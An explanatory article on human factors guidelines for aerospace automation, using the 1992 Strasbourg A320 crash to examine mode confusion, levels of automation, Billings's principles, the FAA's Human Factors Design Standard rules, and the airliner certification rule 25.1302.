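# Human Factors Guidelines for Automation in Aerospace, Robots and Unmanned Systems

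## What are human factors guidelines for automation, and what are they meant to prevent?

Human factors is the study of human abilities and limits, applied to the design of equipment and work. Automation is the use of a machine to perform a function that a person did or could do. A human factors guideline for automation is a written statement of how the machine should interact with its operator, the person who uses or supervises it. Such guidelines cover what the machine should display, when it may act on its own, and how the operator takes back control. The operator may be a pilot, an air traffic controller, an astronaut or someone controlling a robot remotely. Researchers began to write this guidance for aircraft in the 1970s, and aviation authorities, space agencies and armed forces later turned much of it into formal rules.

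The guidelines cover broken equipment, but much of the guidance deals with failures in which a machine follows an instruction exactly and the people in charge do not realise what the instruction was. A 1992 accident in France is a common example, and a good one if the account keeps to what the investigators established.

### The crash near Strasbourg

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountainside 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the crew started the final descent at the correct distance from the airport, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800. It hit the ground just under a minute later, without either pilot trying to stop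 the descent.

The pilots set the descent on the flight control unit, a panel under the windscreen. One knob set either the flight path angle, in degrees, or the vertical speed, in feet per minute, and one small window displayed whichever was active. The captain had correctly worked out from the approach chart that he needed a slope of 3.3 degrees, which the window would show as 3.3 in the flight path angle setting. But in the vertical speed setting, the window dropped the last two zeros, so 3,300 feet per minute appeared as 33. A label showed which setting was active, in letters about a third the size of the numerals. The button for switching settings was some way from the knob, and an identical button right beside the knob changed the altitude reading to metres.

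The Commission could not establish any scenario with certainty, so its findings do not go as far as saying that the pilots confused 3.3 with 33. It rated two scenarios as "quite probable". In one, the pilots believed that the angle setting was active, because they had forgotten to switch or had pressed the wrong button. In the other, they knew that they were in vertical speed and dialled 33 mechanically, because that was the figure from the briefing. A fault in the panel was possible but unlikely. The investigators could not demonstrate a direct causal link between the layout and the accident, and their chapter of conclusions, *Direct Causes of the Accident* (Commission of Investigation, 1993), states only that the design of the controls could have played a part. Later accounts express more certainty. *Automation in Aviation*, a literature review (Gawron, 2019), presents the wrong setting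 as fact, and the FAA's web history of the accident, *Airbus A320-111*, changes "quite probable" to "highly probable".

All the scenarios that have not been ruled out share a second failure, which certainly occurred: nobody noticed the descent. The vertical speed needle reached its limit of 2,000 feet per minute and turned amber. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain saw that the airspeed was too high and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why it was rising. Both pilots were busy lining the aircraft up with the runway. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, a device that sounds an alarm when an aircraft approaches terrain.

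Several terms common in the guidelines apply to this case. A mode is a setting in which the same input or display has a particular meaning, and mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode is active. Feedback is the information a machine returns about its state and the effect of a command. Airbus taught A320 pilots to enter a target on the flight control unit and then check it on the main flight display, but that display did not show the selected vertical speed or angle. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. The crew had a fair amount of it horizontally but almost none vertically. An operator is out of the loop when they have lost track of a process because a machine was running it. This reasonably describes the two pilots, who, in the Commission's judgement, had handed vertical navigation over completely to the automatic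 equipment.

The Commission of Investigation accepted that both men were new to the aircraft (162 hours for the captain, 61 for the co-pilot), hardly spoke to each other, and skipped required height checks. It even thought that their unfamiliarity with the vertical speed display explained more than the display itself did. But it also found that instructors often saw the same mode errors in training, and it estimated from incident reports that crews left one uncorrected for some time about once in every 100,000 flying hours. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), the Commission argued that distraction will sometimes weaken cross-checking whatever the level of training, so the design has to allow for it. Most guidance for automation rests on some version of that argument.

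### Trust, reliance and transparency

Trust is the operator's attitude that the automation will help in an uncertain situation, and reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Reliance does not always reflect trust, since an overloaded pilot may rely on automation that he does not much trust. Misuse is relying on automation when that reliance is unwarranted, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined both terms this way in 1997.

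Pilots have to trust automation to some extent because, as the Commission of Investigation pointed out, a pilot with no confidence in a system would have to check it continuously, which nobody can do. But a pilot with too much confidence checks too seldom. The Strasbourg case involved some of both too much trust and too little. The captain probably had almost total confidence that the autopilot was doing what he had asked, while his airline had declined for years to install ground proximity warnings. The FAA attributes that decision to French trials in the 1970s, in which early versions of the device gave many false alarms, and to the lack of any French rule requiring it. In this case a company disused the technology, but false alarms also lead pilots to disuse it.

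Transparency is how well a design lets the operator see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. It is broader than feedback. Drawing the A320's projected descent against the terrain would have been more transparent than just improving feedback by showing the selected value on the main display.

### Levels and stages of automation

Guidelines often need to say how much of a task the machine has taken over. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale in a 1978 report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. In the form in which later authors usually give it, it runs as follows:

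1. The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
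10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

An autopilot's vertical speed mode doesn't fit a single level of automation. Once the pilot has engaged it, it makes every small pitch correction without the pilot's approval, and the instruments show the result, which seems to fit level 7. But the pilot alone chose the rate of descent, with no advice from the autopilot, which is level 1.

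In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation. The first is acquiring information, as when sensors feed altitude and airspeed to the autopilot. The second is analysing that information, such as predicting when the aircraft will reach a chosen altitude so that the system can level it off there. The third is deciding what to do, and the fourth is carrying out the action. A flight director, which computes steering commands and displays them for the pilot to follow, automates much of the third stage but leaves the fourth to the pilot. An autopilot that moves the control surfaces itself automates the fourth stage too. Under this scheme, vertical speed mode is highly automated in carrying out the action but hardly automated in choosing a target.

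Both schemes describe how work is divided between the operator and the automation, but not whether the operator can tell what the automation is doing. The A320's angle mode and vertical speed mode have the same level on the ten-level scale and the same profile across the four stages, so a designer who had chosen the level of automation carefully could still have built the window that showed 33.

### The first guidelines

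The earliest guidance for cockpits was a set of questions. In 1976 the British ergonomist Elwyn Edwards complained, as Gawron quotes him, of a tendency to automate subsystems wherever possible, "irrespective of desirability". A year later he listed seven questions for designers, including what happens to manual skill when pilots practise it only occasionally, whether control suffers when an equipment failure suddenly brings the pilot into the loop, and whether limits on flying hours still make sense for a job that is mostly passive monitoring. Edwards did not claim to have the answers, and thought that hardly anyone had systematically tried to fit automatic systems to human abilities.

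Wiener and Curry (1980) took up the same complaint in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a paper for NASA. They wrote that the question was no longer whether a function could be automated, but whether it should be, and they suspected that cockpits already had more automation than was best. One of their cases was a twin-engined Nord 262 that took off from Los Angeles in 1979. It had a device that shut down the propeller of a failed engine, so that a pilot under stress could not shut down the wrong one. A hydraulic hose in the device's sensing mechanism broke, and the device stopped the right engine, which was healthy. The crew then shut down the left engine, the only one still producing thrust, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

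Wiener and Curry's most useful distinction was between automating control and automating monitoring. An autopilot automates control and leaves the pilot to monitor it, while a ground proximity warning system monitors the pilot's flying. Designers can choose whether to automate each one separately. Wiener and Curry much preferred automated monitoring, and credited ground proximity warnings with a dramatic fall in collisions with terrain. Fully automating control led to boredom, complacency and loss of skill, while a fully manual cockpit led to fatigue.

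They closed with fifteen guidelines. The first was that operators should find a system easy to understand, so that they can notice and diagnose its faults. The second was that it should do the task the way its users want it done. Older autopilots rolled the wings so much when tracking ground beacons that many airline pilots, out of concern for their passengers, left the feature off even on coast-to-coast flights, which was another case of disuse, though a sensible one. The third was that automation should keep peaks of work from becoming excessive, so that pilots have time to monitor. This is at odds with the concern about boredom, and they admitted that their guidelines contained conflicting ideas and were not specifications. Their evidence came from accident reports, incident reports, and interviews with crews and training managers. Such evidence can establish that a failure happens, but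 it gives little indication of how often it happens or whether a given guideline would have prevented it.

In "Ironies of Automation", a short 1983 paper, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why the trouble was likely to be general. Her main examples came from industrial process control. She observed that a designer automates because people are unreliable, then leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are mostly monitoring and taking over in an emergency. Even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires unusual skill because something has gone wrong, but the operator's skill has faded from lack of use. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.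 Bainbridge drew on existing research and ran no new experiment, and the force of her argument depends on how fast skills fade and how poor monitoring is in a given job. The investigators at Strasbourg listed her among the researchers whose work they had found particularly useful.

### Billings's chain of principles

In another NASA document, *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) tried to give these guidelines a foundation. He defined human-centred automation as automation that works cooperatively with human operators towards stated objectives. Each of his principles builds on the one before it.

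Billings's argument starts from the pilot in command's responsibility for the safety of the flight, for which American regulations grant almost unlimited authority. The pilot must therefore be in command. To command effectively, the pilot must be involved and have an active role, whether flying by hand or managing the people and machines that do the flying. Involvement requires information; without it, Billings wrote, involvement "becomes random". The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, because automation fails, and flight-critical computers are likely to fail in ways that nobody predicted. Monitoring means comparing what a system does with a mental model of what it normally does, so the system must be predictable. Because people are fallible too, the automation must be able to monitor the pilot. Finally, the pilot and the automation must each know the other's intent, because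 neither can monitor the other without it.

On both likely accounts of the Strasbourg crash, the captain intended a descent slope of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot received only a number and a mode, which did not convey that intent. A small label and the movement of the instruments showed what the autopilot would do with the number, but neither pilot took it in.

Billings rightly called the first premise axiomatic in civil aviation. It holds that a human being should be responsible for the passengers' lives and have the authority that goes with that responsibility. This is a value judgement that the law has adopted, so no simulator study could refute it. Wiener and Curry had explicitly made a similar assumption. They did not consider an airliner without pilots unthinkable or technically infeasible, but they ruled it out as socially and politically unacceptable.

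Billings's second reason for keeping the pilot in charge was empirical. People can pick out signals from noise, reason under uncertainty and cope with failures that no designer foresaw, such as the catastrophic engine failure of a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989. He wrote that computers could learn and respond to new situations only in narrow and well-understood domains. That claim was about the computers of 1991, and better ones could make it false without affecting the axiom.

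Most of the later principles are empirical claims, although the word "must" makes them sound like the axiom that the pilot is responsible. Experiments can test whether a pilot with no active role commands less well, and whether an unpredictable system's failures take longer to catch. The step from involvement to information is closer to a matter of definition, since it is hard to say what uninformed involvement would be. Someone who rejects the axiom, and would let a manufacturer or a machine carry the responsibility, may still need the later principles for whoever is left watching the displays. If supervisors turned out to take over perfectly well after long inactivity, "must be involved" would lose its support, even though the pilot would remain responsible. The principles also give no quantities, such as how much information is enough. Billings raised that question but left it open, and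 he warned readers that he had not written a designer's handbook.

*Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996) extended his earlier principles from the cockpit to air traffic management. In a 1997 book, Billings attributed the main problems to four properties of the automation: complexity, coupling (a change in one part affects another), autonomy and opacity.

### Who must obey which document

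These texts are research guidelines, which designers may legally ignore. A design standard sets requirements for equipment and binds a supplier once a customer writes it into a contract. The FAA used its 1996 Human Factors Design Guide this way when buying and developing systems. The Human Factors Design Standard (HFDS) succeeded that guide.

Regulations are legally binding. In 1992 the European rules for large aeroplanes were the Joint Aviation Requirements, part 25, and a manufacturer had to show compliance with them to get its aircraft certified. If a design had features that the rules did not foresee, the authorities could add a special condition for that type alone, with the same force. Advisory material describes a way of complying with a regulation that the authority will accept, but a manufacturer may use another way if it can convince the authority that it works. A process standard,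 such as DO-178A for aircraft software, governs how a company develops and checks a product but does not specify what the operator will see. Companies follow it because authorities accept it as evidence, so its force is mostly indirect. The Strasbourg investigators brought up DO-178A after finding software faults, unrelated to the crash, in a distance-measuring unit.

The A320 had been through nearly all of this. One special condition, which the FAA reproduces, required a clear indication of the active autopilot mode and did not accept a button's position as sufficient. The aircraft had such an indication, and it was working on the night of the accident. The Commission of Investigation acknowledged that the certifying authorities had put particular effort into evaluating the cockpit, but still asked them to revise the regulations to set objectives and criteria for how crews interact with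 automation, taking the likelihood of human error into account. It also asked for a much smaller change, to have the window show vertical speed in unambiguous units. On later A320s, a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appears as -3300.

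## What does a written rule for automation look like?

After the Strasbourg crash, the investigators asked for one window to show vertical speed in unambiguous units. Rules for automation are rarely that specific, because their writers usually do not know what machine a designer will apply them to. The automation chapter of the HFDS, the FAA's design standard, is more typical. It contains well over a hundred short rules, each with a citation to the research or older standard it came from.

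### From guide to standard

The FAA's human factors laboratory wrote the original text as a draft standard. After expert reviewers commented on it, the agency published it as guidance instead, in the *Human Factors Design Guide* (1996). The FAA modelled the guide largely on MIL-STD-1472, the American military's standard for human engineering, and meant it to replace that standard in FAA projects. But a guide had too little authority, and the FAA later acknowledged that its system specifications commonly continued to cite the military standard.

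The guide's automation chapter dealt mainly with maintenance equipment. Ahlstrom, Longo and Truitt (2001) rewrote it in *Human Factors Design Guide Update* to cover air traffic control as well, adding 126 sources and more than a hundred rules. The FAA carried the new chapter into the first *Human Factors Design Standard* (HFDS) in 2003. It also split compound rules so that each contained a single "shall" or "should", and removed every statement it could not trace to a publication. That test was not very strict, since the publication could be another set of guidelines. The current edition, HF-STD-001B (FAA, 2016), runs to 753 pages and came out only fifteen months after the previous one.

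The HFDS covers facilities, systems and equipment that the FAA will manage, operate or maintain, such as a controller's workstation. It does not cover airliner cockpit equipment, such as the A320's flight control unit. Human factors requirements for cockpits are spread across federal regulations, technical standard orders, advisory circulars and industry standards. According to Volpe, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, these requirements often take up only a few pages of a document several hundred pages long.

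The HFDS binds a supplier through a contract. The contract follows a step the FAA calls tailoring, which means picking the rules that matter for the system and rewriting the general ones as specific ones. In the FAA's example, a rule that menu options should be in an order that minimises navigation might become the exact order of the items. Ideally, human factors experts, suppliers, users and programme managers do this together. The FAA warns that a system built to satisfy every rule in the standard would probably cost too much. If nobody yet knows the details of the system, the contract may have to cite a whole chapter and leave the tailoring for later.

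Even a "shall" is therefore open to negotiation over cost, possibly with the supplier taking part. A companion document, the FAA's *Requirements for a Human Factors Program* (2009), sets out the human factors work that the contractor must do, while the HFDS describes the equipment that work should produce. Neither document removes the need for human factors expertise. Ahlstrom (2016) warns in the abstract of the current edition that the standard is no substitute for professional practice, and the introduction to the 2003 edition conceded that an expert might do well without standards while a novice did badly with them.

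### The parts of an entry

All the entries follow the same pattern, though only some have a discussion or an example. Rule 3.1.25 in the FAA's 2003 chapter has the full set:

- The title is "Provide means to check input and setup data".
- An open square in the margin marks it as a "should", a recommendation. A black square would mark a "shall", a requirement.
- The statement is that users should have a way to check how the automation is set up and what information it is working from.
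- The sources are Wiener and Curry's 1980 paper and a later work by Wickens.
- The discussion gives the reason. Automation often fails because someone set it up wrongly, and the user needs to be able to tell that apart from bad input data.
- The example is a system that predicts conflicts between aircraft from two kinds of radar. Its prediction could be wrong because of either radar or because of the algorithm that combines them.

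The discussion is often more useful than the statement, because a designer who wants to depart from a rule can learn from it what problems that might cause. The FAA included discussions partly for that purpose.

According to the FAA's introduction, "shall" marks rules that come from authoritative documents, such as FAA orders and military specifications, or that are comparable to them. "Should" marks good practice that applies in most cases but may involve trade-offs. A "shall" rule therefore need not have better evidence than a "should" rule. In the 2003 chapter, "Place user in command" is a "shall", and its only source is a book by Billings, who took the pilot's authority as an axiom. "Provide effective feedback" is a "should", although experiments could test it.

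A "shall" can also be hard to enforce. One rule requires automated systems to behave predictably but gives no measure of predictability, so a supplier and a customer could argue at length over whether a system complies. An inspector can more easily check the rule that a computer must run a diagnostic test when it is switched on.

### How many rules are requirements

*Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021), a Volpe report to the FAA, reproduces the rules of the 2016 automation chapter as a checklist of 178 rules under fifteen headings.

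| Heading | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| General | 10 | 15 |
| Design and evaluation | 6 | 3 |
| System response and feedback | 0 | 4 |
| Interface | 3 | 4 |
| User acceptance and trust | 2 | 4 |
| Modes | 0 | 8 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 14 |
| Fault management | 12 | 3 |
| False alarms | 0 | 2 |
| Training | 1 | 11 |
| Function allocation and levels of automation | 0 | 8 |
| Information automation | 2 | 14 |
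| Adaptive automation | 0 | 9 |
| Decision aids | 1 | 33 |
| Control automation | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 41 | 137 |

Fewer than a quarter of the rules are requirements, and most of those concern hardware. In the 2003 edition, nine of the twelve requirements under fault management cite military or NASA equipment standards, and they cover tasks such as finding a broken part without disassembling the equipment. All eight rules on modes are recommendations, even though mode confusion was a well-known problem long before 2016. The only requirement for decision aids is the last of Billings's principles, that person and machine must each know the other's intent.

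### The twenty-minute rule

"Limit monitoring time" is one of the few rules that contain a number. It recommends that users not have to perform purely monitoring tasks for longer than 20 minutes at a time. The FAA took it from a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh and a 1996 work on vigilance by Warm, Dember and Hancock.

The discussion under the rule does not quite match it. The rule covers a person who only monitors, while the discussion covers people who become complacent because they have other tasks to do at the same time. According to the discussion, their monitoring got worse in the laboratory in as little as 20 minutes. Complacency, in this literature, means checking the automation too little because one relies on it, often while busy with something else. It differs from a vigilance decrement, which is a steady loss of the ability to keep paying attention to a monitoring task.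 The rule sets no limit for a controller who talks to pilots while a computer looks for conflicts, because she is not only monitoring, even though the discussion describes her situation.

The 20-minute limit is also less strict than it looks. If performance had already dropped within 20 minutes, the limit lets people continue until researchers saw the decline. Elsewhere in the chapter, the FAA cites laboratory experiments in which people alternated between manual and automated control in cycles of about 10 minutes and showed no decline. The tasks may have been quite different, so it is doubtful that the two sets of results are comparable, but if they are, they suggest a limit shorter than 20 minutes.

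Under a neighbouring rule, the FAA reports vigilance decrements in experts as well as novices, in realistic simulations and in real operations. Most of the publications it cites there are from 1948 to 1977, and the chapter gives no figure for how quickly the experts declined. Cardosi and colleagues cite two more recent studies of air traffic controllers. Willems and Truitt (1999) found that controllers had lower situation awareness when they monitored traffic than when they actively controlled it, although they rated their own awareness the same in both conditions. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found that a conflict detection aid improved controllers' performance and reduced their workload in a simulation while it was reliable. When the aid was imperfect, controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

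Both studies give good reason to worry about putting controllers in a passive role, especially since the controllers in the first study did not notice the effect on themselves. But both compared one way of working with another, and the reported results don't show how long a controller can safely watch. The case for limiting long passive watches by professionals is fairly strong, but the 20-minute figure is based on laboratory tasks and could be too long or too short for a given workstation.

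The rule also does not specify how long the break must be, or whether answering one radio call resets the clock. Another rule in the same group recommends that users independently monitor critical functions, which, according to its discussion, need constant attention. Anyone who follows both rules will have to rotate staff, which is up to whoever draws up the roster. Perhaps for this reason, the 2021 report moves the limit out of the automation chapter and into a standard about the design process. It keeps the limit at 20 minutes but rewords the rule to say that designs "should not assume" that users will have to monitor for longer.

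### Applying the rules to an invented aid

Suppose the FAA wants to buy an aid that predicts when two aircraft will come closer together than the rules allow, and proposes ways to prevent it. The FAA's *ATC / Tech Ops Human Factors* (2019) briefing lists a completed handbook for designers of this general kind of tool among the year's accomplishments. In this example, the aid has found two airliners converging at 35,000 feet, six minutes apart. It proposes turning one of them 15 degrees to the right or climbing the other by 2,000 feet. Six rules from the 2016 checklist apply directly to this aid.

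"Automation of high-risk actions or decisions" says that where uncertainty and risk are greater, the aid should do no more than suggest a preferred option, which is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. So the aid should not itself transmit the turn to the aircraft, even if the controller has ten seconds to veto it. The guideline settles the matter only if everyone agrees that a conflict six minutes away is high-risk, and a supplier might argue that it is routine.

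Under a related rule, "Assist user decisions", an aid should provide data for a judgement, not a command that the user must carry out. The controller must clearly be free to refuse the turn. But whether "turn right 15 degrees" is data or a command depends partly on how busy she is. She will probably think it over if there are three aircraft on the screen, but if there are twenty she may just do it, and changing the wording on the display won't make much difference.

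"Prioritize alternatives" recommends ranking the proposals based on an analysis of the mission and the task, so the designer should not simply list the turn and the climb in the order the computer found them. The rule leaves that analysis to the project team. The turn might add two minutes to a flight while the climb needs more coordination with the next sector, and the team has to decide which matters more.

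"When to avoid" lists situations in which a project should not use a decision aid, including problems with obvious solutions, problems in which one option is clearly best, and problems that leave too little time to act on a decision. For the invented aid, the last condition means it should stop making proposals at some point before the aircraft meet, but the rule doesn't specify when. The first two conditions are also awkward to apply, because a solution that is obvious to a controller with twenty years' experience may not be obvious to a trainee. The aid would also have to solve the problem before it could determine that one option was clearly best.

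"Estimate uncertainty and rationale" requires some thought about what the controller needs to see. The aid should indicate how certain its analysis is and give the reasons for that estimate. A percentage would satisfy the rule, as would a shaded band around each predicted track. So would a percentage that was badly wrong, because nothing in the rule requires anyone to check the estimates against what the aircraft later did. (The 2021 draft adds that an aid should offer a recommendation if it is at least 70 per cent reliable, a figure that raises problems of its own.)

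The rule "Alert user when unable to process" means that the aid should warn the controller when a situation is beyond the aid's capability. For example, the aid should not just show a blank screen when it can't find a solution for three aircraft at once. The rule does not help when the aid calculates a plausible but wrong solution from an old wind forecast, because the aid detects no problem to report.

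All six rules are recommendations, so a contract that only cited the chapter would give the FAA little basis for rejecting an aid that did not follow them. Tailoring could fix this. For example, the contract might require the aid to show at most three solutions, ranked by added flight time, and to withdraw them two minutes before the predicted conflict. These numbers are made up. The difficulty with tailoring is that the project has to find the real ones, since the standard shows only where they are needed.

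### Where two rules pull apart

"Keep it simple" recommends the simplest interface consistent with the user's tasks. For the invented aid, that might be two highlighted aircraft and a line of text. But "Allow users to monitor automated systems" is a requirement, and the FAA's discussion of it suggests giving users access to the raw data the automation processes. Another recommendation is that if a decision aid works from processed information, the original data should be visible or accessible. Here that would mean radar tracks, flight plans and winds for every pair of aircraft.

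Although a requirement formally outranks a recommendation, the requirement to show the data applies only "as needed", so the designer still has to decide when to show them. The usual compromise is to show the proposal and keep the data one click away, which Cardosi and colleagues accept for data that are not critical. This is sensible, but a controller is most likely to skip the extra click when she is busiest, which is also when she is most likely to fail to notice that a proposal is wrong.

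The 2016 edition requires an override for automation controls that are critical to the system or when lives depend on it, and it recommends that automation should not be able to veto a user's action unless there is too little time for the user to decide. But it also recommends that the system either prevent the use of potentially unsafe modes or alert the user to the hazard. Suppose the aid has a mode that ignores aircraft flying in formation, intended for military flights. Selecting it for two airliners would hide a real conflict. If the software blocks the selection, it vetoes the controller, who may know that one of the "airliners" is actually a tanker about to refuel the other aircraft. If it only warns her, she may dismiss the warning out of habit.

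The phrase "either prevent or alert" leaves the choice to the designer, with no advice on how to make it. The 2021 draft makes matters worse by splitting it into separate rules. Under the first, the system should prevent the use of unsafe modes. Under the second, it should inform the user if she selects one, which would be unnecessary if the designer had fully followed the first. The draft does add a useful requirement that the system tell the user when it has rejected her selection. A designer might reasonably allow the formation mode after a deliberate confirmation, and then test whether controllers read the confirmation or just click through it.

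### The 2021 draft

Cardosi and colleagues reviewed several parts of the HFDS, but thought automation the most important and urgent, and drafted a complete replacement for the chapter. Their seven headings are:

1. Function allocation and levels of automation
2. General design guidelines
3. Design for effective decision aids
4. Design to minimise human error
5. Design to prevent mode confusion
6. Design to support monitoring functions
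7. Design for graceful degradation and failure

Most of the new headings name a result the designer should achieve, which probably makes them easier to use than a heading such as "Information automation". The draft is also shorter, with 100 rules, of which 20 are requirements. The section on levels of automation contains no rules. It reproduces Sheridan and Verplank's scale but does not recommend which level to choose. The limit on automating high-risk decisions, which mattered most in the invented example, has no new number in the draft and is not among the rules that the report sets aside for other documents.

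Many other rules were moved out of the chapter in consultation with the FAA. Rules about testing new automation with representative users, and under failure conditions, would go into future guidance on operational testing. Rules on training, maintenance and alarms would each go into a separate document, and rules about the design process would go into the FAA's standard for human factors work by contractors. The rule on team coordination would go into a document on human-automation teaming, along with three of the nine rules on adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and machine as the situation changes. The report lists the other six under training.

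There is a good argument for moving such rules out of the automation chapter, because "Test normal and failure modes" describes something a project does, which a designer cannot build into a screen. But a reader who opened only the new chapter would no longer find an instruction to test, and some of the moved rules would not appear anywhere until the other documents exist.

The draft also turns some requirements into recommendations, and the reverse. Giving users an active role is now a recommendation, even though the draft adds the finding about controllers' situation awareness to support it. Predictability also becomes a recommendation, while a clear indication of a mode change becomes a requirement. The new recommendations include one for transparency.

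The most striking omission is "Place user in command", which required that automated systems not remove the user from the command role. It has no new number and is in none of the lists of moved rules, so the authors apparently dropped it, without giving a reason. They apparently also dropped the neighbouring requirement that systems not rely on automation so heavily that people can no longer recover from an emergency. The draft does keep requirements for override and backup, and recommends that operators be able to delegate functions and take them back. These may have been kept because they are easier to inspect than a "command role". They are also narrower, since a controller can have a working override button and still have no real part in running the traffic until she presses it.

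The FAA had apparently not adopted the draft by August 2026, when its web page for the HFDS still gave Ahlstrom's 2016 edition as the reference. The old chapter, including the requirement to keep the user in command, therefore still applies to contracts that cite the current edition. The status of the teaming guidance is less clear, because Cardosi and colleagues describe it in one place as "being developed" and in another as something that may be developed in the future. If the FAA adopted their draft before the guidance existed to include it, Billings's requirement that person and machine know each other's intent would be lost from the standard without a replacement.

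## Which requirements bind the makers of cockpits, military equipment and spacecraft?

The HFDS binds a supplier only as far as a contract cites it, and it doesn't cover airliner cockpits. To sell an airliner, a company must satisfy regulations. Since 2013, the American regulations for large aeroplanes have included 14 CFR 25.1302, which addresses the problem the Strasbourg investigators raised, namely how crews interact with their equipment and what happens when they make mistakes. The section fits on a page and applies to everything the pilots use from their seats to operate the aircraft. Europe had adopted a nearly identical section, CS 25.1302, in 2007.

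### The airliner rule, clause by clause

The eCFR rule *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* begins with a requirement for the applicant, the company seeking approval for a design, and then lists four clauses. The applicant must show that qualified pilots, trained on the equipment, can safely perform every task that goes with it, both for each item alone and for all the items in combination.

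Clause (a) requires the controls and information needed for the tasks, so the applicant has to write down what the tasks are. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the advisory circular that accompanies the rule, calls for more detail than a claim that a display will "enhance situation awareness", because a terrain map and an ordinary flight display both do that in different ways.

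Clause (b) requires controls and information to be clear and unambiguous, with a resolution and precision that suit the task. Pilots must be able to reach and use them in a way that fits how urgent, frequent and long the task is, so a control deep in a menu may be acceptable if pilots rarely need it and never in a hurry. Where safety depends on it, pilots must also be able to tell what effect their actions have had. The A320 window that showed 33 for 3,300 feet per minute would have been hard to defend under this clause. The FAA uses a similar control as an example, writing that pilots must clearly understand that they can use it to set either vertical speed or flight path angle.

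Clause (c) requires the equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously, and its design to let the crew intervene. The FAA takes the first requirement to mean that a qualified crew can know what the system is doing and why, without needing to know its computer code. It recommends that displays show pilots what they have entered, what the system is doing now, what its goal is, what it will do next, and when it changes state. This list is close to a definition of transparency. To intervene, pilots need information as well as controls. When a controller assigns a new altitude, for example, they need to know which mode is active, what options they have for complying, how to select one, and how to check that the aircraft is responding.

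The FAA does not apply clause (c) to systems that run with little or no human involvement, such as digital engine controls and yaw dampers, which suppress side-to-side swings of the nose. Excluding those two is reasonable, but a regulator's choice of which systems to exclude matters, because the function that pushed the nose down in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes also ran without the pilots selecting it.

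Clause (d) requires equipment to help crews manage their errors, "to the extent practicable". The FAA accepts any of four means, alone or together:

- The crew can detect the error or recover from it.
- The effects are evident to the crew, and the aircraft can still fly and land safely.
- Guards, interlocks or confirmation steps discourage the error.
- The system's logic prevents the error from having dangerous effects.

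Pilots can review a temporary flight plan before accepting it. The switch that disconnects an engine's generator drive often has a guard, because nobody can reconnect the drive in flight.

The clause excludes poor manual flying, malice, recklessness and acts under duress. The shorter European text assumes that the crew is "acting in good faith", and the FAA states that its longer list has the same effect. The clause still covers some deliberate acts. For example, if a pilot ignores a genuine alert because he thinks it is another false one, the designer may be responsible for the earlier false alerts that led him to ignore it.

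What counts as "practicable" depends on both cost and operational sense. The FAA does not want so many guards on an engine shutdown control that the crew cannot stop a failing engine in time, and it warns that crews may bypass protections that become a nuisance. But it also rejects an older practice of approving designs known to cause errors and relying on training to deal with them. The Strasbourg investigators had made a similar argument.

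### How a manufacturer shows compliance

Suppose a manufacturer now submits a panel on which one knob sets either vertical speed or flight path angle. It first lists the tasks, then rates the feature for novelty, complexity and integration (how far it depends on other systems). The knob is no longer novel, but a knob with several modes is the FAA's own example of a complex control, and it is closely tied to the autopilot. The manufacturer and the agency agree on which features need extra scrutiny. The manufacturer then draws up a matrix of features against requirements and proposes a means of compliance for each combination. There are five general means:

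- A statement of similarity compares the feature with one that the authority has already approved.
- A design description uses drawings, text or a stated design philosophy.
- An analysis works something out without test participants, such as whether a pilot can see every instrument from the seat.
- An evaluation usually puts people in front of a mock-up, simulator or aircraft. The equipment need not match the final product, and the certifying official is generally absent.
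- A test resembles an evaluation, but the equipment must conform to the design and the official attends.

Many aircraft already have such a knob, but the FAA expects more than a statement of similarity. The applicant should identify errors that commonly occur with similar equipment and explain how the new design deals with them. The FAA also warns that two features approved on separate aircraft may be incompatible in one cockpit. For new ways of managing displays, it does not accept analysis alone and recommends simulator or flight trials of typical situations.

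The FAA states that it is not feasible to set criteria for how often pilots may err in these trials, and that no validated method can reliably predict how likely errors are. A trial without errors may have used scenarios that were too easy, while an error could be caused by the design, the procedures, too little training or an unrealistically hard scenario. The manufacturer and the agency are therefore left to argue over what a result means.

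The Strasbourg case illustrates the difficulty. Investigators estimated that one uncorrected mode error would occur in about 100,000 flying hours. At that rate, 500 hours in a simulator would have about one chance in 200 of including one. Trials that concentrate on approaches can improve those odds, and they might well reveal that pilots confuse the two settings, as training sessions had. But they could hardly measure how often pilots would then fail to notice the mistake. A regulator that rejected the panel would have to do so based on the confusion alone.

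Following the circular does not guarantee approval, because the FAA may ask for more evidence or design changes if it learns that the method has not achieved compliance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes its version of the guidance together with the rule, in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. EASA acknowledges there that some of the guidance will conflict, and that the applicant and the agency must judge which parts apply. It has since consulted on amending both the rule and the guidance.

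### Alerts, and a guide to the scattered rules

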